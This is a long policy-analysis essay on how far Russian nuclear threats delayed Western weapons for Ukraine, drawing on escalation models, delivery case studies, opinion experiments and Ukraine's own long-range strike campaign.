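In the simple model, *p*(*a*) is a fact about the world that the patron tries to discover. In the political scientist Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), the opponent chooses *p*(*a*). A challenger decides how much military power to use, and the defender decides how much nuclear risk accompanies it. Using more power gives the challenger a better chance of winning but always makes escalation more likely.

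In Powell's model, the challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side. A sharper trade-off between power and risk makes fighting at high levels of violence less likely but fighting at lower levels more likely. The two sides in the model fight each other directly, so it fits Ukraine only by analogy, with the patron as the challenger that chooses the amount of force and Russia as the defender that sets the risk. The analogy helps explain why patrons that thought Russia cared more about Ukraine than they did began cautiously, and why they could support a long war while refusing to join it.

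Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions whether more force always means more risk. He points out that evenly matched armies fight longer wars, which leave more time for a false alarm, a misread map or an attack on the wrong command post. In his model, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is *nw*(1 − *w*) ÷ (α + *nw*(1 − *w*)), where *w* is one side's chance of winning by conventional means, *n* measures how accident-prone the conflict is, and α measures how quickly wars of this kind end conventionally. In one illustration, with *n* = 0.04 and α = 0.1, this chance is about 9 per cent in an even war and 3.5 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

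If this holds for Ukraine, aid that only keeps the two armies evenly matched is the most dangerous kind. Schram thinks the same reasoning may explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully, when Powell's model would predict restraint. He adds in the *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025) that Powell's model assumes the defender can set the nuclear risk publicly and credibly, whereas a real government could falsely claim to have adopted a dangerous launch system. Putin's "special" alert of February 2022 illustrates this difficulty, since American officials saw no change in Russia's forces afterward.

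Limits on force can still reduce the danger. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of how nuclear states use conventional force against one another, lists limits on geography, targets, the size of the force and the length of the operation. These limits make accidents less likely and show the opponent that its territory and government are not in danger. But the force also has to be strong enough to win, or the opponent can hold out. Sending arms in small steps keeps to the limits on size and geography but prolongs the war, which adds its own risk, and the arms may never be enough to win. Allison suggests that the Biden administration arguably aimed to prevent Ukraine from clearly losing rather than to ensure that it won, and small steps suit that aim.

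### If the real trigger is defeat

Schram's model covers accidental and inadvertent nuclear war over something that neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war to keep. It leaves out deliberate nuclear use, a danger that matters a great deal in Ukraine. If Putin would use a nuclear weapon to save a collapsing army, a quick and decisive Ukrainian victory might be the most dangerous outcome rather than the safest.

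The learning calculation fails in the same circumstances. Suppose there is again a 30 per cent chance that Russia has a real red line, but the line is imminent defeat rather than a type of weapon. While the front is stable, a new missile has a 0.1 per cent chance of bringing escalation whether or not the line exists. The absence of escalation is therefore no evidence either way, and the patron should still put the chance of a red line at 30 per cent after ten steps or a hundred.

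Suppose the next delivery helps Ukraine surround a Russian army and that, if the line is real, Russia would use a nuclear weapon half the time. With a 0.3 probability that the line is real, the risk of nuclear use is 0.3 × 0.5, or about 15 per cent. A patron that estimated the risk from the number of past deliveries without nuclear use would have put it at 1.4 per cent.

Events fit this second account at least as well as the first. Russia objected to tanks, jets and missiles but let them arrive, while American officials were most alarmed in autumn 2022, when Ukraine threatened to trap a Russian army at Kherson. Losing land does not seem to be enough by itself to make Russia escalate, since Putin did not sharpen his nuclear threats over Ukraine's incursion into Kursk in 2024.

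A patron that fears this trigger would do better to watch how close Ukraine is to a breakthrough and whether the Russian troops in its path can still retreat. It has little reason to worry about whether a missile can fly 80 kilometres or 300.

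## How much of the delay nuclear threats caused

Ukraine would have waited for some weapons even if Russia had had no nuclear arms. Pilots need training, factories take years to raise missile production, and a divided parliament can hold up funding for months. Estimating how much of the delay nuclear threats caused requires subtracting the delay these other factors would have caused anyway. Nobody can do this exactly, because governments have not released the records of their decisions. Allison accepts that he cannot show causation without them.

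The effect of the threats is also hard to separate from the effect of the weapons behind them. A government might withhold a missile because of something Putin said that week, or because Russia has thousands of warheads regardless of what he says. Before the invasion, Putin had demanded that NATO keep land-based missiles out of range of Russia. Allison suggests that Biden may have been thinking of this demand when he refused to send Ukraine rockets that could strike Russian territory. If so, Biden knew the subject was sensitive before anyone threatened him over it.

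*Fear and laughing on Russia's nuclear blackmail attempts in Ukraine*, from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, reports strong indications that Moscow made nuclear threats in private to stop governments from sending long-range weapons, combat aircraft and certain armoured vehicles. Ukraine waited a long time for all of these. The delays do not prove that the threats worked, because Moscow would have objected most to the weapons that already worried Western governments.

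### Rival explanations

The table lists the main explanations for the delays, and what one would expect to see if each were the most important.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Nuclear fear | Limits depend on a weapon's range and targets, and ease when Russia does not react |
| Small stocks | Refusals end when production rises, and weapons already sent carry no limits on use |
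| Training and upkeep | Training starts early, and weapons arrive as soon as crews are ready |
| Coalition unity | Governments wait for their allies and then move together |
| Domestic politics | Delays coincide with elections, budget disputes and hostile polls |
| Other priorities | Weapons go to other regions, or deliveries slow down during peace talks |

The clearest delay with a domestic cause began in October 2023, when Biden asked Congress for about $61 billion for Ukraine. House Republicans held up the money, largely over a dispute about the US border with Mexico, and Congress didn't pass it until April 2024. Russia's nuclear threats had little to do with the delay. But Allison thinks Zelensky promised that February not to fire Western weapons into Russia because he was worried about how Congress saw the risk of escalation.

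The other explanations also overlap with nuclear fear. Germany agreed to send Leopard tanks in January 2023 on the same day that Washington promised Abrams tanks. This looks like coalition unity, but a government may want allies to act with it because it fears being the only one Russia punishes. A chancellor who follows the polls is responding to domestic politics, but the polls may reflect voters' fear of nuclear war.

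ECFR's essay offers some direct evidence of fear. Politicians and officials from several European countries privately told its author that Russia could or would use nuclear weapons if it faced defeat in Ukraine. The author thought it "conceivable" that this fear was the main restraint on their support. But these sources were anonymous and spoke early in the war, and people who fear a Russian defeat have reason to limit total aid, whatever the type of weapon.

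### ATACMS, F-16s and Taurus

Fear of escalation is the best explanation for the delay over ATACMS missiles. Biden gave it as his reason in 2022, and Allison reports that American officials also hesitated because Ukraine was unlikely to accept a condition that it spare Crimea. A shortage of missiles would have been a reason to limit how many Ukraine fired, but it doesn't explain a limit on targets. Washington also kept its ban on firing ATACMS into Russia for more than a year after Ukraine first received them, although it could have lifted the ban without sending more.

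Small stocks probably account for part of the wait. The US Army had fairly few ATACMS to spare and began to receive a replacement only in December 2023. When Ukraine used the longer-range version the following April, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said new production had eased earlier worries about the readiness of American forces. The deadlock in Congress explains little of the wait, because Washington approved the longer-range missiles in March 2024, before Congress passed the funding.

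Ukraine waited 15 months from the invasion for American approval of the F-16, then about 14 more until the first jets arrived in the summer of 2024. Training pilots and mechanics and preparing airfields accounted for most of the second period, since the political obstacle was gone.

Fear of escalation was probably the largest cause of the first 15 months of delay, when Ukraine was waiting for Washington to approve F-16 transfers. Allison writes that Washington was especially cautious because of what the F-16 could do, including possibly carrying long-range cruise missiles. Fear was not the only cause, since Pentagon officials also argued that the jets would cost too much and arrive too late to be the best use of the money. Limited stocks and the need for coalition unity do not explain this wait, because the jets came from European air forces that were replacing them, and many European governments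 had long wanted to send some.

The late approval also delayed the training. If pilots had started training in March 2022, when Ukraine was asking for fighters, and had taken just as long, the first F-16s would have arrived around May 2023, in time for Ukraine's summer offensive.

The Taurus is a harder case because German leaders have changed their reasons but kept the same policy. Scholz warned of nuclear war when he resisted sending heavy weapons in 2022. Later he objected that German soldiers might have to help aim the Taurus, and he implied that British personnel were in Ukraine operating Storm Shadow. His later objection reflects a fear of becoming a party to the war. That could lead to nuclear use, but the fear does not depend on any particular nuclear threat.

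Most Germans also agreed with Scholz about the Taurus missile. In a March 2024 survey by the University of Hamburg (2024), 62.8 per cent opposed sending it, while more than half supported sending ammunition, battle tanks or anti-aircraft missiles. But Scholz had already been arguing against the Taurus for months, so some respondents may have taken their view from him.

Merz had called for sending the Taurus while in opposition. By the time he became chancellor in May 2025, Ukraine had fired American and British missiles into Russia without provoking a nuclear response. If nuclear fear had been the only obstacle, Germany should have sent the Taurus soon afterwards. It did not, which suggests that something else was now enough to stop it. This may have been the reluctance of Merz's coalition partner, Scholz's Social Democrats, or a preference for paying for other weapons. German fears may instead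 have lasted longer than American ones.

### What counts as success

*Russia's Failed Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine* (Arndt, Horovitz and Onderco, 2023) examines Russia's attempt in autumn 2022 to make Kyiv submit, or at least to limit what its forces could do. It suggests that Moscow expected to succeed because it overestimated the usefulness of nuclear weapons, misjudged how much the West cared and misunderstood how the rest of the world would react. Despite its title, the paper does not rule out that Russia's threats slowed the delivery of missiles.

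In October 2022 Horovitz and Arndt (2022) judged that Russia had deterred foreign armies but had been "rather unsuccessful" in dissuading others from sending aid and imposing sanctions. Their paper for the German research institute SWP, *Russia's catch-all nuclear rhetoric in its war against Ukraine*, points out that the West had neither crossed nor questioned Russia's red line against direct intervention. Ukraine had no Western tanks, fighters or cruise missiles at the time, so they must have thought Russia's threats did little to explain why the West was still withholding them.

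Giles (2023) attributed a great deal of the delay to nuclear threats. *Russian nuclear intimidation* called the campaign "a striking success" because Western leaders had openly cited uncontrollable escalation as a reason for withholding essential help. Giles considers the help Ukraine did not get, while Horovitz and Arndt seem to consider the help that continued despite the threats. However, the leaders' statements are imperfect evidence, because a leader who does not want to spend the money or deplete his own weapons stocks may use the danger of nuclear war as a respectable excuse.

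Western restraint can be read as evidence that Russia's nuclear signals worked or that their effect was limited. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), a coded record of the signals, classes most Russian ones as attempts to make the risk of nuclear war seem uncontrollable rather than as explicit threats. It concludes that they influenced Western decisions, but that Western restraint and escalation management limited their coercive effect. Giles would presumably reply that Western restraint was what Russia wanted.

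Allison's position that the threats partly constrained aid is the easiest to reconcile with the delivery record. He also claims that American policy was overcautious from early 2023. Agreeing on definitions would not settle the disagreement over that claim, because the answer depends on how dangerous the untried alternatives would have been.

People who defend the caution deny that Russia's failure to use nuclear weapons showed it was bluffing. UnHerd's *Western escalation with Russia will bring little reward* argues that Russia did enforce its red lines, by intensifying its air strikes on Ukrainian civilians and infrastructure. This fairly answers the claim that Russia never responded, but it is a weaker reason to withhold weapons from Ukraine, because Ukrainians suffered those strikes and kept asking for the weapons. Stein makes a better case for caution, arguing that step-by-step deliveries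 had managed the danger so far but might not always do so.

Her argument and Allison's are largely compatible. Caution made most sense in autumn 2022. By early 2023 the front had stabilised and the risk of sending a given missile had probably fallen, but the United States did not change its policy on ATACMS for most of that year.

Desyatnikov argues that the threats worked on Biden but had stopped working by late October 2025. That month Trump imposed his first major sanctions on Russia, and Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and then a nuclear-powered torpedo. Trump, who apparently mistook these tests for nuclear explosions, ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing. The Kremlin then had to explain that Russia had not tested nuclear weapons. Desyatnikov thinks Trump's unpredictability made him harder to intimidate than Biden.

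Sanctions are a poor measure of nuclear fear, though, because they carry less risk of a military clash than long-range missiles do. If fear had been the main thing holding back American weapons and had faded in 2025, Ukraine would probably have received more of them afterwards. But its shortage of Patriot interceptors continued, and no Tomahawks arrived. The threats may have weakened just as other obstacles grew.

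### What voters think about the risk

Nuclear threats might also work indirectly, by frightening voters. Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner's *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* (2026) is the largest experimental study of this question. It surveyed 10,011 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. The survey ran from June to August 2023, according to *Western populations endorse support for Ukraine* (2026), an announcement by LMU, the Munich university where two of the researchers work.

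In the first experiment, people made four choices, each between two imaginary strategies for supporting Ukraine. The strategies varied at random in nine respects, including the number of deaths, the cost of aid, how much land Ukraine would give up and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

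A 10 per cent risk of a nuclear strike, compared with no risk, made people 9 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy. Raising Ukrainian civilian deaths from 4,000 to 16,000 reduced support for a strategy by 10 points, and letting Russia keep everything it held in 2023 reduced it by 11. Tripling the combined cost of military and economic aid, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the country's GDP, reduced it by only about 5. People therefore took nuclear risk about as seriously as other bad outcomes.

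In the second experiment, each person read about one of six forms of support and rated it and its likely consequences on seven-point scales. People who read about a package of air defences, tanks and combat aircraft rated a third world war 0.3 points more likely than people who read about air defences alone. They also rated Ukraine's chances 0.47 points higher and, on average, liked the package more than the other group liked air defences alone. Sending NATO soldiers raised the perceived risk of a world war by 0.78 points and was the least popular option. The quarter of respondents with the most pro-Western attitudes gave the package with aircraft 5.2 out of 7, while the most anti-Western quarter gave it 2.9.

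These experiments varied the risk that people read about, but did not test whether Russian threats make people believe the risk is high. Wucherpfennig and colleagues come closer in a large German survey about the arms debate. They found that many Germans considered Russia's nuclear threats credible, and that those who did were much less willing to send modern weapons. But the researchers had great difficulty experimentally changing how credible people found the threats, so the link probably rests largely on differences between people that existed before the survey. People who already oppose arming Ukraine may call the threats credible because that supports their view.

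Even if threats change public opinion, they may not change policy. Rudolph and colleagues found broadly similar reactions to nuclear risk in all five countries, although the governments behaved very differently. British respondents chose a strategy with no nuclear risk 56 per cent of the time, and Germans 52 per cent. The risk seems to have mattered slightly more to the British, but Britain sent cruise missiles and Germany did not. Voters also choose parties for many other reasons, and Merz won an election after calling for the delivery of a missile that most Germans had opposed.

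### Nuclear compellence in other crises

Political scientists have looked for a general pattern in past crises, but their results seem to conflict. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something. Nuclear states were no more likely than others to get their way. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory and that using them to punish an opponent would do the user too much harm.

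In the same year, Matthew Kroenig reported that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win a crisis between two nuclear powers. His data covered 20 crises and 52 pairings of opponents (Downes and Glaser 2024, *Compelling with the Bomb*). His explanation is that the better-armed side accepts more risk because it would suffer less in a nuclear war.

The two studies measured different outcomes, so their findings do not strictly contradict each other. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted whether a state complied with a demand, and included opponents without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted who won crises between nuclear states, where winning may mean only that a state deterred a challenge. Neither result is strong evidence about Western arms for Ukraine, because Russia and the United States have arsenals of similar size and discouraging a new delivery is mostly deterrence.

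Downes and Glaser object mainly that such statistics do not test nuclear threats, since nuclear weapons played no part in most of the crises. They count only ten threats since 1945 that combined a demand for change with an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. This 30 per cent success rate shows that nuclear compellence is possible, but ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often it would work in future.

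They also explain why the rate may mislead. A state that expects a nuclear threat and does not think the dispute is worth the danger will usually give way before anyone makes the threat, so the states that do get threatened are the determined ones. Ukraine was determined. It knew it was fighting a nuclear power and had already refused to surrender when its capital was under attack. Threats were unlikely to move it in the autumn, when it was winning. Western governments, however, could reduce the danger to themselves by sending less, without announcing that they had given in.

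### Whether earlier deliveries would have changed the war

Zelensky has said several times that Western hesitation helped make the war long and deadly, according to Real Clear Defense (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but he also knows better than most what his army lacked. Nuclear threats probably caused more of the delay for some weapons than for others.

The best case for an earlier decision concerns ATACMS. When HIMARS rockets arrived in mid-2022, Ukraine used them to destroy ammunition depots, and Russia moved its depots further back. ATACMS could have reached many of the new ones. In June 2023 Russian attack helicopters did serious damage to the Ukrainian columns trying to break through in the south. Ukraine hit two helicopter bases with its first ATACMS that October, after the offensive had failed. The same strikes in May would have saved vehicles and crews, but the minefields,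 which were a bigger obstacle, would still have been there.

Later permission to fire ATACMS into Russia achieved less. American officials said in September 2024 that Russia had already moved its glide-bomb aircraft beyond the missiles' range. Supporters of faster aid can blame this on the long public debate, but Russia could have moved the aircraft after the first strikes anyway. An earlier decision might therefore have given Ukraine about a week of effective attacks and then forced Russian pilots to fly farther. Those gains would have been worth having, but they would not have decided the war.

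Earlier F-16s would have helped Ukraine shoot down cruise missiles and drones. They probably could not have won control of the air over the front, because Russia had many long-range anti-aircraft missiles and Ukraine would have had few jets.

Ukraine may have lost more ground because of the deadlock in Congress than because of the wait for any of these weapons. Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells that winter, and Russia took the town of Avdiivka in February 2024. Russian threats had not held up the shells, which Ukraine needed in far greater numbers than any missile.

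More Western armour might have made the most difference in autumn 2022. Russia was short of infantry until its newly mobilised men reached the front, and it had not yet built the defences that stopped Ukraine the following summer. For Ukraine to have trained crews by September, its backers would have had to agree to send tanks in the spring, when Scholz was refusing. With more armour, Ukraine might have advanced further from Kharkiv or cut off some of the Russian troops at Kherson before they could withdraw. But American officials feared that Putin might use a nuclear weapon if those troops were destroyed. By 2023 it was safer to send tanks, but Russia had dug in and the tanks could achieve much less.

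## What Ukraine could do alone and what depended on its patrons

Ukraine built its own weapons while Washington and Berlin argued about how far their missiles should be allowed to fly, and it used them on targets its patrons would have preferred it not to hit. Since 2024 it has damaged a radar that warns Russia of nuclear attack, occupied part of a Russian region, destroyed long-range bombers and set fire to refineries as far away as the Urals. Russia has responded with conventional weapons each time. But Ukraine still needs American interceptors to stop most ballistic missiles and foreign satellites to detect them.

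### Radars, Kursk and the bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations, one at Armavir in southern Russia and the other near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs showed damage at Armavir but little at Orsk, which is well over 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Moscow complained to Washington. That August a Russian deputy foreign minister said the Americans had heeded the message, according to a Russian report that Allison cites. Washington disapproved of the strikes, but it had not supplied the drones, so it could not withdraw permission to use them.

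Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024, in the first foreign invasion of Russian soil since the Second World War. Kyiv hoped to draw Russian troops away from the Donbas and to gain land it could trade. Biden said in the first week that the operation had created "a real dilemma" for Putin. By the end of the month Ukraine claimed to hold about 1,300 square kilometres and 100 settlements. Russia sent tens of thousands of soldiers to Kursk, and later North Koreans, but kept advancing in the Donbas. It retook Sudzha, the main town, in March 2025 and said in April that it had cleared the whole region.

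Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's bombers from inside Russia on 1 June 2025. Its agents had smuggled in 117 small drones and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorry drivers took to places near several airbases. The roofs opened by remote control, and pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile-phone network. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine and beyond the range of any missile that Kyiv had asked its patrons for.

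The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit closer to 20 and destroyed about ten. Even that is a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds most of these types. Allison calls it unprecedented for a non-nuclear state to do such damage to a nuclear deterrent. Ukraine had not told Washington beforehand. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, warned that the risk was "going way up" because Ukraine had struck part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Trump said Putin had told him that Russia would have to respond. Five days after the attack, Russia launched more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this retaliation, although it had launched attacks nearly as large before.

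### The refinery campaign of 2026

Ukraine has attacked Russian refineries since early 2024, most heavily in autumn 2026. Its drones hit 16 major refineries between 30 October and 25 November, according to a Reuters count in Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). Average daily gasoline output was 24 per cent lower in November than in October. One industry source estimated that output was about 20 per cent below domestic demand. Russia imported 370,000 tons of fuel by sea, mostly gasoline, and 130,000 tons from Belarus. The share of filling stations with gasoline fell from 90 per cent on 10 November to 49 per cent on 29 November, according to an app that collects drivers' reports.

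Some figures for this campaign make its effects sound greater than they were. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), from a Ukrainian military news site, says the month's attacks affected around 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity, but a refinery counts as affected even if it reopens within days. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters report of 18 November, says refineries were processing 45 per cent less crude oil than in late October. Because the refineries had closed gradually, average processing for November up to then was only 5 to 10 per cent below that of September and October.

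Russia responded with more intense drone and missile attacks of its own. In mid-November Ukraine also struck the Kerch Bridge, the target Moscow had encouraged Western governments to worry about most. Russia retaliated with missiles against three bridges in Kyiv, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Ukrainian site vlasti.net. Medvedev's article on Russia's right to use nuclear weapons appeared a few days later.

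The United States responded more harshly to the refinery strikes than it had to the attacks on radars or bombers. By 10 October, Trump administration officials had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped striking the refineries, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US threatens to cut off intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026). They also threatened to suspend European purchases of American weapons for Kyiv, according to a CNN report summarised in NV's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). On 11 October Trump announced an energy ceasefire that neither side acknowledged accepting. Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks and then resumed on a larger scale.

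Fear of nuclear war probably had little to do with this pressure. Trump had just made a deal for Russia to export diesel to the United States, and each refinery fire made it harder for Russia to deliver. By early November, the deal was also in trouble because tankers carrying the diesel were turning back, apparently because they could not find buyers, according to Meduza's *Reuters* (2026).

### How home production weakened the patrons' veto

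Patrons that supplied Ukraine with missiles could set conditions on their use and refuse to send more if Ukraine broke them. They could not do this with weapons Ukraine made itself, although they could still withhold money, parts or intelligence. Ukraine therefore gained the most freedom at the longest ranges, where its patrons had been least willing to help. On 23 November 2026, Ukrainian drones set fire to a refinery in Perm, about 1,500 kilometres from the front (Zoria, 2026, *Russia’s Perm refinery sits some 1,500 km from the front line*). That is roughly five times the range of the ATACMS, the longest-range missile the United States has supplied.

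Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of deep strikes that Ukraine carries out with its own weapons. The share must be very high for targets as distant as Perm because, apart from missiles, the only foreign weapons Ukraine is known to have used for deep strikes are British drones, which it began using on mainland Russia only in August 2026.

Most of the damage comes from propeller-driven drones, which are slow and carry fairly small warheads. Refineries are good targets for them because they are large, exposed and flammable. Ukraine has also developed faster, jet-powered weapons, which *Peklo to Palyanytsia* (Kuragina, 2026) describes in detail. The Long Neptune, adapted from an anti-ship missile, carries a 260-kilogram warhead up to 1,000 kilometres. The smaller Bars can fly 700 to 800 kilometres, and an operator can steer it during the final approach. Its developer calls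 it a missile but registered it as a drone because Ukrainian rules let new drones enter service quickly.

The Flamingo is the largest of these weapons. Its maker, Fire Point, builds it from carbon fibre, used jet engines and old bombs (Korshak 2026, *Ukraine’s New Carbon Fiber Budget Missile Delivers Hits and Damage*). The company advertises a range of 3,000 kilometres, and the missile has hit factories 1,400 kilometres away. But only 12 of 53 known launches, or 23 per cent, hit their targets, according to a count from public sources (Katola 2026, *How good is Ukraine’s Flamingo missile?*). The true rate may be lower, since an explosion at a factory is easier to notice than a missile that crashes in a field. Russia claims to have shot down more than 90 Flamingos in the summer of 2026 alone, far more than the count includes, though it has reason to exaggerate.

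Production figures also require caution. *From a garage to deep inside Russia* (Navot, 2026) reports that Fire Point makes thousands of drones and about 100 cruise missiles a month. That would be 1,200 missiles a year, less than half of the company's target of 2,555. Even this rate is hard to reconcile with the small number of known launches, unless Ukraine is storing many of the missiles or most launches leave no public trace. Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said the company would reach its target later than planned because money from the European Union had not arrived on time, according to Lenta.ru's *На Украине сдвинули сроки производства 2555 ракет «Фламинго» в год* (2026).

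Kuragina also cites shortages of turbojet engines and slow, expensive European certification as obstacles. Home production has therefore not made Ukraine independent of its patrons. They can no longer veto a particular strike, but they still have considerable influence over how many missiles Ukraine can build.

### Interceptors, warning and targeting

Ukraine has become good at shooting down slow drones with cheap drones of its own. Ballistic missiles are much harder to hit because they fall at several times the speed of sound and may arrive within minutes of launch. Ukraine relies mainly on the Patriot against them, and in 2025 Lockheed Martin delivered only about 620 of the Patriot interceptors best suited to ballistic missiles, for all its customers. A shortage of a French component was holding up production in late 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by vlasti.net.

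The Institute for the Study of War thinks Ukraine is probably trying to make up for its shortage of air-defence interceptors by hitting Russia's oil industry and the bases from which it launches attacks (Katola 2026, *Ukraine is hitting Russian oil, petrochemicals, and strike bases*). Destroying a bomber on the ground prevents it from launching missiles, but Ukraine cannot eliminate the threat from ballistic missiles this way, because Russia fires them from launchers that are small, numerous and easy to move. Ukraine also cannot yet respond with ballistic missiles of its own. Militarnyi reported on 2 December that Ukraine had approved one, the FP-7, for military use but had not begun mass production.

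Ukraine also depends on American satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. With their warnings, people have a few minutes to reach shelter and Patriot crews know where to look. European governments and private companies can provide many of the photographs Ukraine uses to choose targets, but Europe has no comparable network for detecting launches.

Long-range strikes need intelligence too, even when Ukraine makes the weapons. A drone that has to avoid air defences for hundreds of kilometres is much more likely to reach its target if its planners know where the radars are. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence had been helping Ukraine plan the route, altitude and timing of attacks on Russian energy sites. Putin has long claimed that Western specialists target precision missiles without Ukrainian participation. He has an obvious interest in saying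 so, because it lets him treat a Ukrainian strike as a Western one, and Ukraine plainly chooses many of its own targets.

### Services that a supplier can switch off

An army owns a missile once it is delivered, but the supplier of a service, such as intelligence, satellite internet or an AI model run abroad, can cut off access at any time.

Trump used this power in March 2025. After quarrelling with Zelensky at the White House on 28 February, he suspended arms deliveries and then, on about 5 March, intelligence sharing. The American company Maxar also cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images through a US government account. On 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington resumed arms deliveries and intelligence sharing the same day. Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) cited the episode as proof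 that Washington could do it again.

Russian troops broke through near Sudzha that week, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the missing intelligence. The lack of intelligence probably made the retreat harder, but Russia had been attacking the only good supply road into Kursk for weeks and would likely have retaken the town anyway.

The suspension was far better designed as compellence than anything Russia had tried. Washington wanted something specific and could easily keep up the pressure, and Ukraine could expect the help to return if it complied. These are close to the conditions Schelling set out. The concession was modest, since Zelensky had already offered a truce in the air and at sea, but Ukraine made it within a week.

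The relationship later recovered, and by August 2026 intelligence sharing had returned to full strength while Ukraine was attacking Russia's oil industry, according to *‘Everybody loves a winner’* (Livingstone, 2026). The threats over refineries came two months later. On 13 October Russia fired five ballistic missiles and more than 100 drones, and Zelensky said Ukraine had received no advance warning (Murdoch, 2026, *US continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Trump says amid Russia deal backlash*). Trump insisted that sharing continued. The next day Ukrainian officials said that some key kinds of intelligence appeared to have stopped (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*).

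Satellites and analysts sometimes fail, so one missed warning does not prove that Washington had carried out its threat. But Ukraine could not check whether the Americans were withholding information. A supplier can therefore reduce intelligence sharing without admitting it, which is much harder to do with shell deliveries.

Starlink gives similar power to a private company. Ukrainian troops have used its terminals since the first weeks of the invasion to communicate and to send video from drones. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in "a major act of war". According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear threats thus seem to have influenced a businessman who did not have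 to answer to voters or allies for his decision.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a Starlink shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during the counter-offensive of autumn 2022. His company, SpaceX, called the report inaccurate. Later disputes include battlefield reports in October 2026 that somebody was slowing the service. Raufoglu's *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* mentions these reports alongside the missing US intelligence.

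Ukraine could carry on its refinery campaign without Musk's approval because a drone can reach a refinery without Starlink, on a route programmed before launch. It still wanted his permission to guide strikes inside Russia with Starlink, because an operator needs to see through the drone's camera and steer to hit a train or a missile launcher that may have moved.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

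Nuclear threats did not deter Ukraine from attacking Russia. It struck nuclear early-warning radars, held Russian land and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. In mid-November 2026, two years after Russia's doctrine began to allow a nuclear response to a massive drone attack, Ukraine launched the largest overnight drone attack of the war, according to Russian defence ministry figures. Ukraine's government expected to lose the country if it stopped fighting, so it had less to fear from threats than its patrons did.

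This explains why Ukraine attacked but not why Russia held back. Russia may have held back because none of the attacks brought its state or army close to collapse. At its largest, the Ukrainian foothold in Kursk covered less than 0.01 per cent of Russia's territory. Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack after losing some bombers, because it keeps most of its long-range warheads on submarines and land-based missiles. It also has other early-warning radars. The refinery strikes have caused fuel shortages and queues, but Russia can import some fuel and repair many of the plants.

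According to Skuratov, the Institute for the Study of War argues that years of strikes and operations on Russian territory have not increased the real likelihood of nuclear use. This is a fair judgement about the kinds of attacks Ukraine has made so far, but it gives little indication of what Putin would do if Ukraine were about to retake Crimea or destroy a large Russian army, as it threatened to do at Kherson in 2022.

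The refinery campaign is harder to classify because its damage accumulates. No single strike threatens the Russian state, so Russia has no obvious moment for a nuclear response, even if the total harm becomes severe. Ukraine is in effect weakening Russia's red lines in small steps, as its patrons did when they sent arms.

Putin also has other ways to respond. UNITED24 Media's *Putin Prepares for Another Winter of War Despite Russia's Economic Strains* summarises a New York Times report that Western intelligence agencies believe he means to fight on through the winter despite heavy casualties, recruitment problems and a weak economy. Officials who know the findings say he thinks continued drone and missile strikes on Kyiv could weaken Ukrainian resistance. Ukraine's shortage of interceptors makes that belief easier to hold, and while he holds it, he has little reason to risk using a nuclear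 weapon.

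## What would make a new security guarantee credible

A ceasefire would give Russia time to rebuild its army and attack again. Ukraine therefore wants a security guarantee in place when the fighting stops, and since 2025 its supporters have discussed one modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty. The guarantee will deter Russia only if Russian leaders expect the guarantors to honour it despite the same nuclear danger that helped keep those states out of the war in 2022.

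### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

The idea became prominent after Trump met Putin in Alaska in August 2025. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said that Putin had accepted "robust security guarantees", which might include "Article 5-like language", according to Just Security. A draft peace plan that November was much weaker. It offered Ukraine a bland assurance of reliable guarantees, but would have limited the size of its army and banned NATO troops from its territory, according to the article from Aberystwyth University. In December, American officials again promised "Article 5-like" guarantees, according to *US Offers Ukraine NATO-Style Security Guarantee, Making Peace Deal With Russia Unlikely*.

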